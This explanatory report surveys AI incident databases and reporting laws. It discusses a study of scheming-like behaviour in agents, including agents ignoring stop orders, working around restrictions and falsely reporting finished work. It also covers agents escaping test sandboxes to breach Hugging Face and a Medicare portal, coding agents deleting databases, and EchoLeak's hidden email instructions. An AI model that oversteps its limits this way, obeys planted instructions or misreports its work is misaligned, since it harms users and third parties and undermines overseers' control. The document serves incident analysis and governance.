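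One partial remedy is to study shares instead of totals. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's records into 14 themes and follows each theme's share of coverage. This removes the effect of growing interest in AI as a whole, but a theme's share can fall even as its incidents increase. In the MIT AI Incident Tracker, the proportion of AIID incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while systems that generate video, voices or images came to account for about half of all reports. Capability and robustness failures may still have increased, but more slowly than deepfakes.

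### Chatbots and self-harm in 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately, using whatever public data exist. Their main example is conversations in which people in the United States turn to a chatbot for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, and they count such a response as harm whether or not an injury followed.

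They first searched the databases. AIM returned 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025, a nearly tenfold rise, but after they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025. The AIID, though much smaller, yielded two individual cases in 2024 and six in 2025.

The AIID search also showed that an automatic tally can be very misleading. The language model estimated how many instances of harm each entry contained, and its total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two entries caused almost all of the increase. One concerned an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking, which doesn't measure how many users a chatbot had failed. Mengesha and colleagues treat database totals as lower bounds on harm, but the 2025 total is not a safe lower bound for the question they asked.

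The researchers based their main estimate on company and market data. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers used ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot web traffic and the proportion of its users in the United States to estimate how many Americans used any chatbot each week. That number grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Applying the 0.15% to each week gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

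OpenAI had also published test results on how often its models responded badly. The researchers converted these into failure rates of 60% up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. They multiplied each month's conversations by that month's rate and got 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
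|---|---|---|---|
| AIM matches | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Individual cases after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Harm per conversation therefore fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level, even though the number of harmful conversations rose. (The paper inverts the fraction, writing 3/1.7, which would give about 1.8.) Mengesha and colleagues call this combination "mitigating", meaning that exposure is growing while each exposure becomes less harmful.

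The result depends on large assumptions. The researchers applied a figure from October 2025 to two whole years, and ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot. OpenAI's failure rates came from deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% may be far too high for ordinary ones. If the overestimate stayed constant, it would cancel out in the comparison between years, but nobody outside the company can check whether it did. The problem could also be getting worse among teenagers without this showing in the average. Teenagers feature in most of the prominent suicide cases and are heavy users of companion chatbots such as Character.AI.

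The improvement also comes entirely from OpenAI's failure rates. The share of users in distress is fixed at 0.15%, so the harmful share can fall only if the assumed failure rate falls. The incident databases barely affect the result, because their totals are tiny compared with estimates in the millions.

To allow for error, the researchers gave each harm estimate a 95% range of a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate a 95% range of a factor of 1.5. They chose these factors by judgement. They then drew many random combinations of values and classified each one. Harm per conversation falls in roughly 82% of the draws and rises in about 13%, while the rest show too little change to classify either way. The model uses the difference between those two figures, about 69%, as the confidence in the direction of the trend, and labels the remainder "unclassifiable". Dividing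 the 69% in proportion to the falling and rising draws gives the published weights of 58.6% for "mitigating" and 9.8% for "escalating", with 31.6% left unclassifiable. The 58.6% is therefore deliberately cautious, but it does not account for the possibility that OpenAI's figures are unrepresentative.

The method works better for self-driving cars, because US regulators require companies to report certain crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.4, and the weight on "mitigating" in the model is 91%. The mileage is still an estimate, but the crash count doesn't depend on which crashes journalists chose to cover.

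Deepfake investment scams are much harder to assess. The AIID had 13 matching incidents for 2024 and 21 for 2025, but the language model estimated between 23 and 970,166 victims in 2025. The FBI received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud that year, of which only about 4,400 mentioned AI, and older surveys suggest that fewer than 5% of fraud victims complain to the authorities or a consumer body. Nobody knows how many people saw a fake advertisement and ignored it. Mengesha and colleagues therefore left the trend unclassified, although reports of malicious uses such as scams have grown faster than any other kind in the AIID.

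## Whether public catalogues help with risks from the most capable AI

Failures of the most capable AI often have no outside witness, whereas the victim of a car crash or an investment scam can go to the police or a newspaper. If an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use websites or accounts by itself) gets round a safeguard during a company's own tests, perhaps only the staff who read its logs will find out.

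*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) argues that the AIID and the OECD's monitor are poorly suited to such failures. Journalists tend not to report technical failures in which nobody dies. The records also appear days, weeks or months after the event, while a government trying to contain a misbehaving agent might need to know within hours.

One of their own examples illustrates the delay. An agent kept clearing out a user's inbox after the user had repeatedly told it to stop. This appears to be AIID Incident 1542, dated 23 February 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists it among the entries added between May and July, at least nine weeks after the event.

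### Looking for misbehaving agents on X

For the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried collecting cases from a faster source, the screenshots and shared chat links that people post on X. They looked for "scheming", which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only misaligned, so most of their cases do not meet the full definition.

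A keyword search collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model then applied a deliberately lenient filter for relevance, which left 183,420 posts, though the paper's abstract calls them transcripts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, with instructions to choose the lower score in unclear cases. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents.

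Of those, 516 scored exactly 5. A score of 5 means that scheming-related behaviour is a more likely explanation than an ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is somewhat doubtful. One incident scored 8 and none scored 9. On a test set of 52 posts, the model's scores agreed with the human consensus (weighted kappa of 0.77) slightly better than two human reviewers' scores agreed with each other (0.70).

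Typically, an agent worked around a restriction, ignored an instruction or reported work it had not done. Most of the damage was small or easy to undo. In serious cases, such as when agents deleted live databases, the researchers could not establish that the agents had pursued hidden goals. They may have misunderstood what the users wanted.

The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Growing exposure might explain it, since companies released a series of more autonomous models during those five months. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that people may also have become more willing to post good evidence.

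A sample from X also over-represents programmers and AI enthusiasts, and it misses what employees see at work but can't post because of confidentiality. Some screenshots may be fake. The method is least able to detect the most dangerous failures, because users who don't realize an agent has deceived them won't post about it.

The study does make it likely that some behaviour previously seen in experiments also occurs in ordinary use. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AIID held only a small fraction of the incidents they collected, though many of the minor ones might not meet its harm test. They want someone to track minor disobedience by AI systems because a rise could give warning before a catastrophe, as near misses do in aviation. That is a reasonable hope, but it depends on serious failures developing from minor ones, and five months of posts cannot establish that they do.

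### A registry of agent failures

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, took the more conventional approach of building a catalogue, theirs just for agents. They searched incident databases, security advisories, court records, research papers and the press, found 602 candidates, and merged duplicates, leaving 487 records. For each one they noted separately how the event became public and whether anyone had suffered a real consequence.

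| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed responsibly, usually to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Kumar and colleagues warn against reading the 38% in the bottom row as the chance that an agent failure does harm, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble and the proportion depends on who publishes. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, 24% involved realised harm, but the figure rises to 31% if the findings of one prolific security website are left out. Failures without an attacker look especially harmful, but people have little reason to publicise those that hurt nobody.

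The registry is more useful for designing tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test involved an attacker planting malicious instructions. The registry's 92 failures without an attacker, which include destructive commands that nobody had asked for, are documented reasons to also test how agents behave when they are not under attack. The registry's makers work for a company that sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

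Even a catalogue built for agents can only record what its sources contain. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show how the safeguards performed. The field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record.

### What an investigator needs

Those blanks matter because the same failure can have different causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes into flaws in the system, such as bad training data or a poorly written standing instruction; conditions of the task, such as a malicious web page; and errors in how the agent noticed, interpreted or acted on information.

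To tell these apart, an investigator would want the complete log of what the agent received and did, including its written reasoning. The investigator would also need the exact model version and settings, a history of recent changes, and a list of the agent's tools and permissions. In a serious case, the investigator may need to run the same version again under the same conditions.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to illustrate the problem. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose private data. Public advisories explained this, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for its user's or had recognised them as suspect and followed them anyway. Copilot's written reasoning might show which, although a model's stated reasoning does not always reflect what drove its behaviour.

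Outsiders seldom get the prompts, design details and logs behind an incident, because prompts contain personal information, companies guard the design of their systems, and logs expire. In 2025, for example, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports include redacted logs and that developers keep the full versions for investigators who request them. The AIID's editors have no power to require developers to hand over these logs.

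### How the AIID handled the breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of their hacking ability escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 21 July. The AI Incident Database lists the breach as *Incident 1604* (2026). Atherton's roundup includes that number in the batch added by the end of July, so the editors added it within about two weeks of the disclosure.

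On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three companies during tests. An internal investigation had found the breaches, according to coverage collected by the AI Incident Database. The database lists them as Incidents 1627 to 1629. It had probably added them by 11 August, when Atherton wrote that it already included agent cases from late July. It dates all three to Anthropic's announcement, so they appear later than they happened when incidents are sorted by date.

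The Australian case took much longer to enter the database. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page lists it as Incident 1707 and dates it to 18 June. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks and entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal, though it is not known to have reached anyone's personal Medicare information. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the government did not hear of it until September. The incident number is higher than that of the newest entry in September, so the entry was added more than ten weeks after the event.

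Sometimes even the developer doesn't know about a failure until later. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The tip is now Incident 1751. Another Anthropic model, which was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real website between May and August, which the company also disclosed in October. In such cases faster editing would save a few days at most, because most of the delay comes before publication.

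Once a case is public, an AIID entry can add much to the first account of it. The entry for Incident 1604 collects 12 reports, including statements from both companies and a Reuters story that the agents had also compromised a customer of another firm, Modal Labs. It includes a technical reconstruction that outside researchers published on 25 September, and a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier. The editors' timeline marks some of the agents' attempts as unconfirmed. Most of this was not in OpenAI's first statement.

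The OECD's monitor, by contrast, split the story into at least three records. *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) appeared on 20 July, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) a day later, and *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) on 28 July. The earliest record's summary does not name OpenAI, so a reader who found only that record would not learn whose agent it was.

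The AIID also includes some near misses and laboratory failures. Its *Incident 1633* (2026) covers 19 unsanctioned actions that Anthropic and OpenAI models took on the live internet while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing them. The institute contained the activity and found no resulting harm, but it published a report that the editors could use. The database's *AI agent system developers* page lists an OpenAI agent that compromised one of the company's own chip-design servers during an evaluation. To fit that case to a definition based on harm, the editors named OpenAI as the harmed party.

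The AIID therefore depends on what others publish, as its critics say, but its rules do not exclude such failures. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many remain unpublished, and the database's counts cannot be used to estimate the number. Only 11 of the 148 entries added from May to July concerned agents or cybersecurity, but Atherton cautions that the groupings partly reflect what the editors chose to research.

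### What developers have to report

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, points out that several jurisdictions already had reporting laws when these breaches happened. Yet the public learned of the breaches from AI companies, victims, government testers and independent researchers.

California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold. The public cannot obtain developers' reports through a records request, but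 the law provides for anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadlines range from two to 15 days, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who consider even these too slow for an emergency. Under a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, developers would also report the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident. But GovAI notes that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers, so a notification may not help others avoid the same failure.

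New York's RAISE Act covers critical harms from frontier models, which it defines by the money and computing power spent on training them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, explain that the act requires developers to have safety protocols, audits and reporting processes, and creates an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law.

The US federal government has gone further in defining incidents but not in requiring developers to report them. In October 2026, three agencies responsible for technical standards and cybersecurity published voluntary guidance on what they call control incidents. Hoefer describes these as cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's hidden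 instructions were the main cause. The guidance also covers near misses and gives developers channels for reporting both to the agencies. It asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and find the root cause before restarting a system. A White House task force said that month that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but it was still designing the process.

GovAI would make much of this compulsory. It proposes that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use of its models. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious cases. To make that possible, developers would have to preserve specified data, and AI agents would need more reliable identification so that victims could trace them to their operators. GovAI also wants developers to plan fixes, regulators to check that they make them, and the lessons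 to be shared across the industry.

These proposals would provide most of what aviation investigators have and the AIID lacks. Fear of lawsuits already discourages companies from writing down their failures, and that fear would grow if reports became more detailed. GovAI suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. The protection would need careful limits, since a report that shields a company from its regulator could also leave victims without evidence. None of the proposals has a record of results in AI yet.

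### Open models and agents already in use

Matias and Zhang object that laws about frontier developers are too narrow. A threshold based on training costs misses cheaper models that have become capable, and it is a poor guide to what an agent can do once someone connects it to a bank account or a hospital's records. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people use it.

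Open models are a particular problem because anyone can download and run them, so the original developer may never see a failure. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang therefore want every company that supplies or deploys a system to have reporting duties. They concede that there are no reliable methods for dealing with models that are rewarded in training for misleading investigators, and that there are not yet agreed standards for AI incident reports.

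The AI Incident Database includes cases in which suspected China-linked hackers reportedly used agents against Taiwanese government systems, an attacker used an agent called Hermes in the network of Thailand's finance ministry, and coding agents deleted their users' files or databases. A law addressed to the largest developers would not require the attackers, the ministries or the users to report anything.

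For these cases a public catalogue may be the only shared record, and once someone has checked the entries, its totals can serve as a rough lower bound on the number of incidents. Matias and Zhang also want to make reporting less burdensome, because they think the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. Submitting an article to the AIID already takes almost no effort. But a new incident normally needs a published source, so a small firm whose agent wiped a client's records would first have to make the failure public.
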